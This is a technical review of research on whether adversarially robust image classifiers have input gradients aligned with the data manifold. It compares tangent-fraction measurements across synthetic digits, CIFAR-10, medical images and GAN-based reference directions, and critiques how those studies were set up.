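The gradients showed clearer facial structure as the fraction rose, which suggests a link between tangent gradients and perceptual alignment. However, an attack that tries to recover faces from a network's gradients worked worst on the network with the highest fraction. Peng and colleagues attribute this to that network's lower accuracy. They ran one attack per network, so the small rise in attack success before the drop could be chance.

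To save computation, Peng and colleagues applied the reward to the sum of the logit gradients over all classes. Adding the same function to every logit changes this sum, so a network's rewarded fraction can rise without any change in its predictions. The fraction of the sum can also exceed the average fraction of the individual gradients, although Peng and colleagues state that it never does. For example, if the first coordinate is tangent and the second is normal, the gradients (1, 10) and (1, −10) each have a fraction of 0.10, while their sum, (2, 0), has a fraction of 1.

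The same arithmetic affects any study that measures logit gradients. The gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) each have a fraction of 0.995. If they are the gradients of a two-class network's logits, the posterior gradient points along their difference, (0, 2), and has a fraction of 0. A high fraction for the logit gradients guarantees nothing about the posterior gradient unless the logit gradients are exactly tangent.

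### Comparing fractions between datasets

The chance value depends on k/d, so the same fraction can mean very different things in different settings. The table gives the chance value for several settings and the R that a fraction of 0.40 would imply in each.

| Setting | k | d | Chance value √(k/d) | R at a fraction of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated digits, 32 × 32 pixels (Bordt and colleagues) | 10 | 1,024 | 0.099 | 19 |
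| The same digits enlarged to 256 × 256 (Bordt and colleagues) | 10 | 65,536 | 0.012 | 1,248 |
| CIFAR-10 (Bordt and colleagues) | 144 | 3,072 | 0.217 | 3.9 |
| Chest X-rays (Bordt and colleagues) | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.354 | 1.3 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 pixels (Peng and colleagues) | 256 | 12,288 | 0.144 | 9.0 |
| Faces, 224 × 224 pixels (Peng and colleagues) | 512 | 150,528 | 0.058 | 56 |

Bordt and colleagues give the chance value for the X-rays as 0.20, but the dimensions they report give 0.35. A fraction of 0.3 would be well above chance if the value is 0.20, but below chance if it is 0.35. When they enlarged the digit images, which multiplies d by 64 but leaves the manifold's structure intact, the fractions fell for the gradient and for every gradient-based explanation method they tried. They conjecture that alignment gets harder as k/d falls.

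The simplest correction is to divide t by its chance value. On the small digits, this turns fractions of 0.31 and 0.68 into 3.1 and 6.9. But the highest possible value is √(d/k), which is 10 for the digits and only 2.8 for the X-rays, so the results still aren't on a common scale. Another option is (t² − k/d)/(1 − k/d), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a fully tangent gradient. It gives 0.09 and 0.46 for the same two fractions, and is suited to measuring how much of the gradient is tangent beyond chance.

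R is the most direct of the three measures for the off-manifold account, because the account concerns relative sensitivity and R is 1 at chance whatever the dimensions. R can reverse a ranking based on the tangent fraction. Peng and colleagues' most aligned network has a higher tangent fraction than Bordt and colleagues' ordinary digit network (0.406 compared with 0.31) but a lower R (9.3 compared with 11).

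All three corrections assume that k is right. For real photographs, k is the number of values the experimenter's autoencoder uses to encode an image. Bordt and colleagues used 144 for CIFAR-10, and Srinivas and colleagues used 128. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the dimension of single CIFAR-10 classes from the distances between neighbouring images and found about 20. Their method underestimates the dimension when there are few images, and the whole dataset may vary in more ways than one class. But if the true dimension were near 20, most of the 144 supposed tangent directions would be normal to the manifold, and the measured fraction would wrongly count any part of the gradient along them as tangent.

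Formulas in k and d also don't correct for smoothness. Realistic changes to a photograph mostly vary gradually from pixel to pixel, so a smooth vector tends to score above chance even if it is unrelated to the particular image. Robust gradients would therefore have higher tangent fractions under the smoothing account too. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that averaging a network's loss gradient over 50 noisy copies of an image raised the gradient's tangent fraction. Projecting the same gradient onto the tangent space of a different image would give a stricter baseline than a random vector. If the gradient scores about as high there, its fraction reflects the general smoothness of images rather than the manifold at that point.

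## Synthetic datasets whose manifold is known exactly

A low tangent fraction on photographs may come from a poor estimate of the tangent space rather than from the gradient itself. Images generated by a known function avoid this problem, because the function's derivatives give the tangent space exactly.

### The generative recipe

Bordt and colleagues get such a function by training a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress images and restore them. Their recipe has five steps:

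1. Train the autoencoder on an existing dataset. Its encoder compresses each image to k numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, called the prior.
2. Pass the dataset through the autoencoder and train another network, the labelling function, to predict the original labels from the codes and the reconstructed images.
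3. Draw new codes from the prior and decode each one into a new image.
4. Label each new image with the labelling function.
5. Differentiate the decoder at each code. The derivatives form the matrix J described above, the decoder's Jacobian, whose columns span the tangent space.

A classifier then trains on the new images and labels as it would on any dataset.

The recipe needs a generator that makes good images from short codes. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best variational autoencoders use codes almost as long as the image. When the code length k is close to the image dimension d, even a random vector would lie almost entirely in the tangent space. They therefore applied the full recipe only to handwritten digits.

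Bordt and colleagues started from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and called the result MNIST32. It contains the generated digits discussed above, with k = 10 and d = 1024, split into 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The labelling network reproduced 96% of the original test labels. To improve image quality, they kept each generated image with probability p², where p is the labelling network's probability for the class it chose. They therefore kept an image with p = 0.99 98% of the time, and one with p = 0.5 a quarter of the time.

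### Results on the generated digits

The average tangent fraction of 0.31 given above is for a small convolutional network with over 99% test accuracy on MNIST32, and the 0.68 is for an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. At each step of the adversarial training, Bordt and colleagues drew the attack's Euclidean radius at random from 1, 4 and 8 and ran 100 attack steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a digit made of 100 white pixels has a Euclidean norm of 10, so the largest attacks could erase most of it. The network with the 0.68 average may therefore have been trained against unusually strong attacks.

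Both values are far above chance, but chance is easy to beat on digits. Small changes to a digit mostly alter pixels on or near its strokes, so the tangent directions are nearly zero over much of the background. If the tangent directions involved only n pixels, random noise confined to those pixels would have a tangent fraction of about √(10/n), which is 0.31 for n = 104 and 0.68 for n = 22. A network that had only learned to ignore the background could therefore come close to the ordinary network's score, but it could not plausibly reach the robust network's, because a digit covers far more than 22 pixels.

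Bordt and colleagues also measured Input × Gradient, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value and so is zero on black background. Its average fraction was 0.40. They repeated the whole process ten times, from training the autoencoder to training the classifier, and Input × Gradient was the most aligned method in nearly every run. These repetitions used only ordinary networks, so they don't test the increase from 0.31 to 0.68 with adversarial training. However, that increase is large, and adversarial training also raised the fraction on the three other datasets where they tried it.

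For MNIST256, Bordt and colleagues added a final decoder layer that enlarges the image to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation. The layer is differentiable, so the tangent space is still known exactly. They attribute the lower fractions on these images to the lower ratio of k to d, but they also replaced the small network with an 18-layer one, which could explain part of the drop.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noise, had a higher tangent fraction than the plain gradient on the enlarged digits. Bordt and colleagues contradict themselves about the original digits, MNIST32. They write in one place that SmoothGrad improved on the gradient on every dataset, and in another that it did not on MNIST32. If the second statement is right, averaging failed to raise the tangent fraction on a dataset where adversarial training more than doubled it. This would be evidence against the simplest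 form of the smoothing account, though other amounts of noise might have changed the result.

### How alignment changes during training

On MNIST32, the fraction starts at chance because an untrained network's weights are random. During ordinary training, it rises quickly in the first steps, then falls as the network fits the labels more closely. It doesn't fall later in adversarial training. Part of the final gap between the two networks therefore comes from the ordinary network losing alignment it had gained early in training.

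Bordt and colleagues then trained a network on random labels. They turned off dropout (the random disabling of units during training) and trained for 3,000 passes through the data so that the network could memorise the labels. They report that it still learned some properties of the manifold. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so the true class probabilities are the same everywhere and the true posterior gradient is zero, which means the alignment in this run can't come from approximating that gradient. An above-chance tangent fraction is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about its classes.

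Linear subspaces offer a simple explanation for the early rise. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data that lie on a flat k-dimensional subspace through the origin, so that every point has the same tangent space. Their network is

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0)$$

with m hidden units. The output weights u_i stay fixed at ±1/√m, and gradient descent trains only the vectors w_i, whose entries start as random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. As in the linear model above, every update is a combination of data points, so the part of w_i normal to the subspace never changes.

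The input gradient is the sum of u_i w_i over the active units, those for which w_i·x is positive. Its normal part is therefore a sum of untrained random vectors. Writing a for the fraction of units that are active at x, Melamed and colleagues' upper and lower bounds are

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,(d-k)}{2d}}\;\le\;\|(I-P)\nabla_x N(x)\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2a\,(d-k)}{d}}$$

Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d−k)/16). With the dimensions of MNIST32 and half the units active, the normal part has a length between 0.50 and 1.0, however long training lasts. The tangent part typically grows as the network learns to separate the classes, so the tangent fraction rises. The argument applies to any labels, including random ones.

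This leftover randomness makes the network fragile. Melamed and colleagues prove that, when the normal space has many more dimensions than the network has units, moving data points along a single normal direction can flip the predicted class of every one, though the required distance differs between points.

The bounds imply two remedies that don't involve an attack. The first is to use smaller initial weights, which shrinks the normal part in proportion. The second is to add a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² on the weights, which multiplies the normal part by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the step size, while training on the data keeps renewing the tangent part. With the ordinary values η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 50,000 steps reduce the normal part to 8% of its starting length.

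Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data's subspace and to unrestricted ones, but barely changed its robustness to perturbations within the subspace.

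For data on a flat subspace, the off-manifold account's mechanism provably works, but adversarial training is only one way to trigger it. An attack moves training images off the subspace, so the updates begin to change the components of the weights normal to it. Weight decay also shrinks these components, without moving any images.

A flat subspace can't explain the later fall on MNIST32, because the normal part of the gradient would stay constant. Curvature may be responsible, because the tangent space of a curved manifold differs from image to image, so an update computed at one image can add to the normal part of the gradient at another. The optimiser may also be responsible. Bordt and colleagues used Adam, which scales each weight's update separately and so can push updates out of the subspace even when the data are flat. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

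### Perfect accuracy without alignment

Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can make no errors on its data and still have gradients normal to the manifold at half of the points. Their manifold is a closed curve, so k = 1. In three dimensions, it starts at (−½, 0, 0) and runs along the edges of a cube to (½, 0, 0), (½, 1, 0), (−½, 1, 0) and (−½, 1, 1), then returns to the start by a longer route. The curve alternates between moving along the first coordinate and along another one. They choose the return route so that exactly half of the curve's length runs along the first coordinate, and they round the corners to make the curve smooth. The same construction works with more coordinates.

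The label of a point is the sign of its first coordinate, x₁. Removing points with |x₁| below a small number γ leaves a gap between the classes. The classifier is an infinitely wide two-layer network with the largest possible margin for weights of a fixed size. The margin is the network's output in favour of the correct class at the data point where that output is smallest.

The proof first shows that only two kinds of hidden unit are needed, one active for x₁ above −γ and the other for x₁ below γ. To do this, it checks known conditions for a maximum margin, namely that these units separate the two hardest points, at x₁ = γ and x₁ = −γ, as well as possible and that no other data point has a smaller margin. The resulting function depends on x₁ alone, so its gradient at every data point is a multiple of (1, 0, …, 0). This vector is tangent to the curve wherever the curve runs along the first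 coordinate and normal to it elsewhere. Making γ and the rounded corners small enough raises both the tangent and normal shares above 49%.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that generalisation alone does not align gradients. The example supports a stronger conclusion, because this classifier is also as robust as the data allow. Its decision boundary, x₁ = 0, is at least γ from every data point. Points of opposite classes come within 2γ of each other, so no classifier can tolerate larger perturbations at all of them. Adversarial training with a radius below γ would find no errors to correct, yet the tangent fraction is 0 on half of the data. (A penalty on the gradient's length might still flatten the function along those edges, since they lie well away from the boundary.)

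Here, a step normal to the manifold can lead to another part of the same manifold where the label is different. This contradicts the off-manifold account's assumption that a normal step leads away from all realistic images. It isn't clear how often such steps reach another class with real images, whose classes are usually separated by distances much larger than the perturbations used in training.

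### Classes on separate manifolds

The classes may also lie on separate manifolds. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) defines a task in which one class lies on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre. In the version described in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), the radii are 1.0 and 1.3 and both classes are equally common. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes each sphere as the manifold of one class and the true boundary as another sphere.

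The most robust classifier compares the length of x with 1.15, halfway between the radii. Its gradient points towards or away from the centre, which is normal to the spheres, so its tangent fraction is 0. In 500 dimensions, each sphere has 499 tangent directions at every point, so a random vector has a tangent fraction of 0.999. Learning this task perfectly would therefore lower the fraction from almost 1 to 0, the opposite of what the off-manifold account predicts.

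The score and margin accounts fit this case better. If both spheres are blurred with Gaussian noise, each class's density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the conditional scores and the posterior gradient all point along the radius too. The image vector x also points along the radius, so the gradient is perfectly aligned with the image up to sign, as the margin account would suggest.

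Real networks fall short of this ideal. Gilmer and colleagues found misclassified points on the spheres themselves even when the test error was below 1 in 10 million. A perfect classifier's output is constant over each sphere, so any part of a network's gradient that is tangent to the sphere is an error. According to *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues also showed that it becomes extremely difficult to train standard architectures to be robust on this task in high dimensions. This makes the prediction of a zero tangent fraction harder to check on a robust network than to derive.

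MNIST32 makes the opposite assumption, that all ten digits share one connected manifold. Changing a latent code gradually can turn a 1 into a 7, so the direction that changes the class has a tangent part. Bordt and colleagues extend their argument about uniformly spread data to classes whose densities all decrease in the same way with distance from the shared manifold. Each density then factorises as

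$$p(x\mid y)=h(\text{distance from }x\text{ to the manifold})\cdot p_{\mathcal M}(x_{\mathcal M}\mid y)$$

where x_𝓜 is the nearest point on the manifold and p_𝓜 is the density along the manifold. Dividing by the density of all the data cancels h, so what remains changes only along the manifold. Under these assumptions, the posterior gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier is entirely tangent, so a high fraction on MNIST32 can't separate the score and off-manifold accounts.

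### Data with a known optimal classifier

Such comparisons are more informative if one can compute the true posterior gradient. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2021), Richardson and Weiss built realistic image datasets for which the Bayes-optimal classifier can be computed efficiently. On some of these datasets, the optimal classifier was robust but ordinarily trained convolutional networks were still vulnerable, so the task did not require their vulnerability. One could also use these datasets to measure directly whether adversarial training brings a network's gradient closer to the true one.

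The answer can depend on how much Gaussian noise one adds to the data, as a variant of the earlier two-pixel example shows. The first pixel is unchanged, but the second, whose standard deviation is 0.1, now has a mean of 0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B instead of zero in both. The second pixel therefore carries a little information about the class, in a direction normal to the x₁ axis, which serves as the manifold. For two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix Σ, the posterior gradient points along Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B), where μ_A and μ_B are the class means. The table gives this direction for the Bayes-optimal classifier of the noisy data.

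| Noise added to each pixel | Gradient direction | Tangent fraction | Cosine with the noise-free gradient | Accuracy on noise-free data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 10) | 0.20 | 1 | 86.8% |
| 0.1 | (1.98, 5) | 0.37 | 0.98 | 86.3% |
| 0.5 | (1.6, 0.38) | 0.97 | 0.42 | 84.4% |

With no noise, the optimal gradient is mostly normal to the manifold, because the second pixel varies so little within each class that even a small difference between classes is informative. Noise hides this difference, so the classifier comes to rely on the first pixel and loses a little accuracy. Its gradient becomes more tangent to the manifold but less like the true posterior gradient of the clean data.

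Every row still equals a difference of scores if the scores are taken at that row's noise level. An experiment on such data could therefore reject the score account if it used clean-data scores and confirm it if it used blurred ones. It would also show that the gradient becomes more tangent to the manifold, as the off-manifold account predicts, and that this results from averaging over noise, which is the smoothing account's explanation.

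### Images made from formulas or by larger generators

Exact tangent spaces are also available without a decoder. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) designed two sets of 32 × 32 images to test estimates of a manifold's dimension. In the first, each image contains k squares at fixed places, and only their brightness varies. The manifold's tangent directions are pictures of the individual squares. These directions are the same for every image, so the manifold is a flat subspace.

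The second set replaces the squares with k soft blobs whose centres are fixed and whose widths vary between images. Widening a blob brightens a ring around its centre. The ring's radius depends on the blob's current width, so the tangent space changes from image to image. For k = 10, a standard linear method estimated 136 dimensions instead of 10 because the manifold is strongly curved. With suitable labels, comparing the two sets would directly test whether curvature causes the late fall in alignment that Bordt and colleagues observed.

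In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele built FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in different typefaces, altered by known transformations such as rotation. They used it to search for adversarial examples on the manifold and concluded that these are ordinary generalisation errors, whereas unrestricted attacks leave the manifold. For a given letter and typeface, the tangent directions only move or distort the letter, so the label is constant along the manifold, as on the concentric spheres. A low tangent fraction on such data could therefore mean that the classifier has correctly learned to ignore rotation.

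*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin et al., 2020) introduces OM-ImageNet, a dataset of images closer to photographs. They were made with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Every image has a known latent code, so the generator's derivatives give the tangent directions, just as a decoder's do. The paper uses OM-ImageNet to train classifiers against attacks on both the latent code and the pixels.

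### Whether generated images are too simple

The main objection to MNIST32 is that a decoder's images are smoother and simpler than real ones. Using a diffusion model trained on the real MNIST digits, Stanczuk and colleagues estimated 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, compared with 10 for all the digits in MNIST32. Older methods based on distances between neighbouring images gave only 13 or 14 for real MNIST, but they also gave only 34 to 40 for synthetic images that had 100 dimensions, where the diffusion estimate was 98 or 100. Stanczuk and colleagues also found that an autoencoder's reconstruction error levelled off near the diffusion estimate. MNIST32 therefore probably omits most of the ways real digits vary.

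In MNIST32, all the digits lie on one connected manifold, which must have the same dimension everywhere. Real digits can't lie on one connected manifold if 1s have 66 dimensions and 9s have 152, as Stanczuk and colleagues estimate. However, these figures are the highest of many estimates for each digit, and errors in the diffusion model may account for some of the difference. Keeping images with probability p² simplifies the data further because it leaves fewer ambiguous digits near the class boundaries.

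Using images that lie exactly on a known manifold also favours the off-manifold account. In MNIST32, every image lies on the decoder's surface, so a network can ignore the normal directions at every image without losing accuracy. A real photograph contains texture and sensor noise that a small decoder would discard, and some of this may carry information about the class, like the second pixel in the table above. Suppressing it would then reduce accuracy, so robust training might not suppress it as completely.

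MNIST32 also consists of digits on an empty background. Bordt and colleagues ranked its pixels by how much of a change to each pixel alone lies in the tangent space, without using the classifier. They compared this ranking with those from explanation methods by removing the highest-ranked pixels and retraining the network. By this test, the tangent space ranking identified the important pixels better than any of the explanation methods did. So on MNIST32, knowing where images vary is almost as good as knowing where the class information is. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that this would not hold if the images contained irrelevant objects.

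Still, knowing the tangent spaces exactly removes a serious source of error. The rise from 0.31 to 0.68 can't come from a badly estimated manifold, and one can change the labels or the number of pixels while keeping the manifold's structure. But if a latent variable barely affects the image, its derivative still counts as a full tangent direction once the basis is orthonormal. I would trust the MNIST32 finding that robust training makes gradients more tangent when the classes share a smooth manifold, but I would not expect the size of the effect to carry over to photographs.

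Later work has mostly used more realistic data, whose manifold is known only approximately. Peng and colleagues, for example, took their tangent directions for face images from the pre-trained autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The decoded faces look very similar to the originals, but the classifier trains on the originals, which lie only near the surface of images the decoder can produce.

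## Tangent directions estimated from autoencoders and GANs

No known function generates real photographs, so experimenters approximate the photograph manifold with an autoencoder. They encode each real image x, rather than drawing a random code, and decode the resulting code into a reconstruction x̂ that approximates x. They then differentiate the decoder at that code and orthonormalise the derivatives, as for generated images.

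Most of the computation goes into the decoder's derivatives. The code in Bordt and colleagues' paper runs one backward pass through the decoder per pixel value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a retinal photograph. Forward-mode differentiation would take one pass per latent dimension, or 144 for the CIFAR-10 image and 6,272 for the retinal photograph.

This method uses the tangent space of the decoder's surface at x̂ to approximate the tangent space of the photograph manifold at x. Bordt and colleagues narrow the gap between the two by changing the data. They pass the whole dataset through the autoencoder and use the reconstructions, with their original labels, as the classifier's dataset. As in MNIST32, every image then lies exactly on the decoder's surface, but here the codes come from real images instead of random draws.

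### Fractions on photographs and medical scans

Bordt and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and retinal photographs with and without diabetic damage. On each dataset, they compared an ordinary network with one trained against adversarial perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

| Dataset | d | k | Chance value | Range of the plotted fractions | Ordinary network's accuracy |
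|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 94.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 89% |
| Retinal photographs | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 92% |

Adversarial training raised the fractions on all three datasets. Bordt and colleagues show this only in histograms, without averages, and they give the attack settings only for MNIST32. The CIFAR-10 and retina plots end at 0.50, so even for the most tangent robust gradients, at least 75% of the squared length is normal to the estimated manifold.

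The only reported average for ordinary gradients on real images is 0.27, from a CIFAR-10 user study with a pool of only 15 cases. With k = 144, this gives an R of 1.6, so moving along an average tangent direction changes the logit about 1.3 times as much as moving along an average normal one. That difference is small compared with the ordinary network on MNIST32, where R is 11.

The X-ray row explains the conflict over the chance value noted earlier. If chance were 0.35, nearly all the plotted X-ray gradients would fall below it, yet Bordt and colleagues report that gradients exceed chance on every dataset. Their X-ray classifier started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, and such networks take three colour channels as input. If they copied each grey image into three channels, d would triple to 172,032 and chance would be 0.20, the value they report.

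### Two papers that disagree about ordinary networks

An R of 1.6 conflicts with the finding of Srinivas and colleagues that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks respond more to normal perturbations than to tangent ones. Their autoencoder had k = 128. For each image, they drew random noise, projected it onto the estimated tangent space or the normal space, added it to the image, and measured the Euclidean length of the change in the network's outputs. With sufficiently strong robust training, the networks responded more to tangent perturbations instead.

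The length of the perturbations may explain this conflict. Gaussian noise projected onto the normal space is about √(2944/128) = 4.8 times as long as Gaussian noise projected onto the tangent space. If Srinivas and colleagues didn't rescale the noise after projecting it, normal perturbations would have the larger effect even at R = 1.6.

But not rescaling would create another conflict, because tangent perturbations would then have the larger effect only if the tangent fraction exceeded √½, or about 0.71, and the robust CIFAR-10 gradients of Bordt and colleagues stay below 0.50. Srinivas and colleagues probably did rescale, since they describe "an input perturbation of a fixed size" and their supplement labels perturbations by Euclidean length.

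The training data are a more promising explanation. Srinivas and colleagues don't mention training on reconstructions, which suggests that they trained their classifiers on the original photographs. Originals contain texture and fine detail that a code of 128 numbers can't hold. Some of this detail helps to identify the class, and an ordinary network can learn to use it, which makes the network sensitive in directions normal to the manifold estimated by the autoencoder. Reconstructions lack this detail, so a network trained on them should be less likely to become sensitive in those directions.

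Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020) provide some indirect support in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*. They measured the average absolute cosine between the image and the gradient of the predicted class's logit, a version of the alignment that Etmann and colleagues proposed. It was 0.008 for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. A random vector with 3,072 entries would average 0.014, so these gradients were less aligned with the image than random vectors are on average.

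Photographs and a decoder's tangent directions both consist largely of smooth regions. An ordinary network trained on originals may therefore respond less than average to smooth changes in general, and its tangent fraction could well be below chance. However, the measurement covers only one direction per image and uses a logit gradient, which depends on the arbitrary function g.

The classifiers' accuracies count against the explanation. Bordt and colleagues' classifier reached 94.1%, almost the same as the 94.39% that Zhu and colleagues' ordinary network reached on the original images. Either the 144 numbers preserve nearly everything a classifier needs, or the 94.1% is for a network trained on the original images. If the network was trained on the original images, the two papers used the same kind of data and still disagreed.

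The two measurements also weight images differently. Bordt and colleagues compute a fraction for each image and weight all images equally, whereas an average change in output gives more weight to images where the network is steep. Suppose the squared sensitivities per tangent and per normal dimension are 2 and 1 at one image, and 50 and 100 at another. The tangent-to-normal ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and suggest more sensitivity along the manifold. But the summed squared sensitivities are 52 and 101, which suggests the opposite. Both papers' results could be correct if the gradients of ordinary networks are both largest and least tangent to the manifold near decision boundaries.

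The two papers may also use different outputs. Bordt and colleagues use the predicted class's logit. Srinivas and colleagues define the outputs as class probabilities but take gradients of the logits elsewhere in the paper, so they may have recorded either. The perturbation size could matter too, because the gradient gives a good approximation to an ordinary network's output only over very short distances.

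A single experiment could separate most of these explanations by training the same architecture once on originals and once on reconstructions. It would measure both networks against the same tangent spaces, using perturbations small enough that the response is proportional to their length. Neither paper reports this comparison. Until someone runs it, the claim that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are more sensitive off the manifold depends on the experimental setup. Both papers report that robust training shifts sensitivity towards tangent directions.

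### Distance from an estimated manifold

Another approach, which doesn't use tangent spaces, is to attack the network and measure how far the resulting adversarial example lies from an estimated image manifold. Bordt and colleagues credit Kim, Seo and Jeon's *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* and work by Stutz and colleagues with showing that adversarial examples of robust networks lie closer to the manifold. Those papers suggested that adversarial training restricts loss gradients to the manifold.

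This distance is not very sensitive to a gradient's tangent fraction. If an image lies exactly on a flat manifold, moving it a distance ε along a gradient with tangent fraction t leaves it ε√(1 − t²) from the manifold. For the tangent fractions on MNIST32, 0.31 and 0.68, this gives 0.95ε and 0.73ε, so more than doubling the fraction shortens the distance by less than a quarter. On CIFAR-10, going from 0.27 to 0.50 would shorten it by 10%.

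Reconstruction error hides even more of the effect. If the original photograph already lies 3ε from the estimated manifold, in a direction perpendicular to the attack, those two CIFAR-10 distances become 3.15ε and 3.12ε. Subtracting the clean image's own distance doesn't recover the original difference, because perpendicular distances add as squares. The comparison also requires perturbations of equal length. An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds moves the image further against a robust network, which raises the distance for a reason unrelated to the gradient's direction.

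### The direction towards another class

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues use generative adversarial networks (GANs) to estimate a single direction. For an image x of class y, they first find the wrong class c whose decision boundary is nearest, using a linear approximation of the network. The reference direction Δ runs from x to the closest possible image of class c. They measure alignment as the average cosine between Δ and the gradient of f_c − f_y, the difference between the two classes' logits. This difference doesn't depend on g.

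Δ was chosen because, for a given Δ, a gradient better aligned with it means more robustness if the network is linear around x and around the closest image x′ of class c, so that a flat boundary separates them. The gradient is then perpendicular to the boundary, and the distances from x and x′ to the boundary add up to the length of Δ times the cosine of the angle between Δ and the gradient.

On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the length of Δ is always 0.3, so the average distance to the boundary should be 0.15 times the average cosine. The measured ratios were between 0.148 and 0.151. A correlation between robustness and alignment here is close to an identity, as it is between off-manifold robustness and the tangent fraction.

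For real images, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues estimate Δ in two ways. For datasets with two classes, a generator takes x and directly produces a change to add to it. A discriminator checks whether the changed image belongs to the other class, and a penalty keeps the change short. For more classes, they take an existing GAN whose generator G makes an image from a code z and a class c, and search for

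$$z_c^*=\arg\min_z\;\frac{\|x-G(z,c)\|^2}{d}+\lambda\frac{\|z\|^2}{d}$$

where λ controls how strongly the search prefers typical codes. The estimate of Δ is then G(z*_c, c) − x. Searching for a code that reproduces a given image in this way is called GAN inversion.

They tested both methods on synthetic data where the true Δ is known. The direct method's estimates had an average cosine of 0.87 with the true direction on the spheres and 0.89 on images of large and small squares. Inversion reached 0.66 on smaller images of squares.

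The table gives the average cosine between Δ and the gradient for three kinds of network. The networks in the last column were trained with an extra loss term that favors a higher cosine.

| Data | Source of Δ | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained to align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | Exact | 0.659 | 0.851 | 0.886 |
| Squares | Exact | 0.026 | 0.222 | 0.926 |
| Digits 3 and 5 | Direct | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.678 |
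| Chest X-rays (chronic lung disease) | Direct | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0.163 |
| MNIST | Inversion | 0.075 | 0.181 | 0.592 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inversion | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.025 |

Adversarial training raised the cosine on every dataset. On ImageNet, an ordinary network had a cosine of 0.000, and five robust ones had cosines between 0.004 and 0.009. These values are tiny, since even a cosine of 0.041 is an angle of almost 88 degrees, though the average for random directions would be zero.

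Poor inversion probably accounts for some of this. If the error in the estimated Δ is unrelated to the gradient, the measured cosine equals the true cosine times the cosine between the estimated and true Δ. That second cosine was 0.66 on squares, and correcting for the same value on CIFAR-10 would raise the result only from 0.041 to 0.062. But inversion is likely to be worse on photographs. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found that it failed more often when the target class was "airplane" or the photograph had a white background. On the squares, it also reproduced background variation poorly.

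The method subtracts the original photograph, so any background the generator can't reproduce ends up in the estimated Δ. One could also invert the image for its own class y and use G(z*_c, c) − G(z*_y, y), so that errors common to both inversions cancel.

The squares results show that a network can become robust without its gradient pointing at the nearest image of another class. The adversarially trained network had a cosine of 0.22 and the network trained for this alignment had 0.93, but an attack needed almost the same Euclidean length to fool each of them on half the images (61.3 and 61.9).

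Δ is more relevant to the score account than to the off-manifold account. Blurring a class with very little noise makes its score at x point towards the nearest image of that class. Since x lies among the images of its own class, that class's score is much smaller there, and the difference between the two scores points roughly along Δ. On the spheres, Δ is normal to the data manifold, so a gradient with a cosine of 1 to Δ would have a tangent fraction of 0.

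Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also compared Δ with the image itself as a reference direction, which bears on the margin account. For adversarially trained networks, the cosine with Δ was higher on all their datasets except the spheres, where the two cosines are equal by construction, and ImageNet, where the average was 0.008 for Δ and 0.015 for the image. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained with different radii, robustness had a correlation of 0.996 with the cosine for Δ and 0.994 with the cosine for the image. We can't tell from these results which of the two directions robust training favours on photographs.

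### Choosing k and trusting the decoder

The choice of k can change the result considerably. If only 20 of the 144 estimated CIFAR-10 directions are truly tangent, in line with Salvatore and colleagues' estimate, and the other 124 behave like normal ones, an ordinary gradient with a measured fraction of 0.27 has an R of 5.3 instead of 1.6. If k is too small, real variation counts as normal to the manifold. The 128 and 144 dimensions in the two CIFAR-10 studies are too similar to explain their disagreement.

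Accurate reconstructions don't guarantee accurate derivatives either. Training fits the decoder's output at each code, and two decoders with nearly equal outputs can have quite different derivatives. The derivatives with respect to code coordinates that hardly affect the image may be mostly error. The singular values of the decoder's Jacobian would reveal such directions, and one could recompute the fraction without them. Original photographs introduce a further error, because the tangent space is computed at x̂ and the gradient at x. If the manifold curves between the two points, even a perfect decoder gives the wrong tangent space for x.

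### Smooth images and smooth gradients

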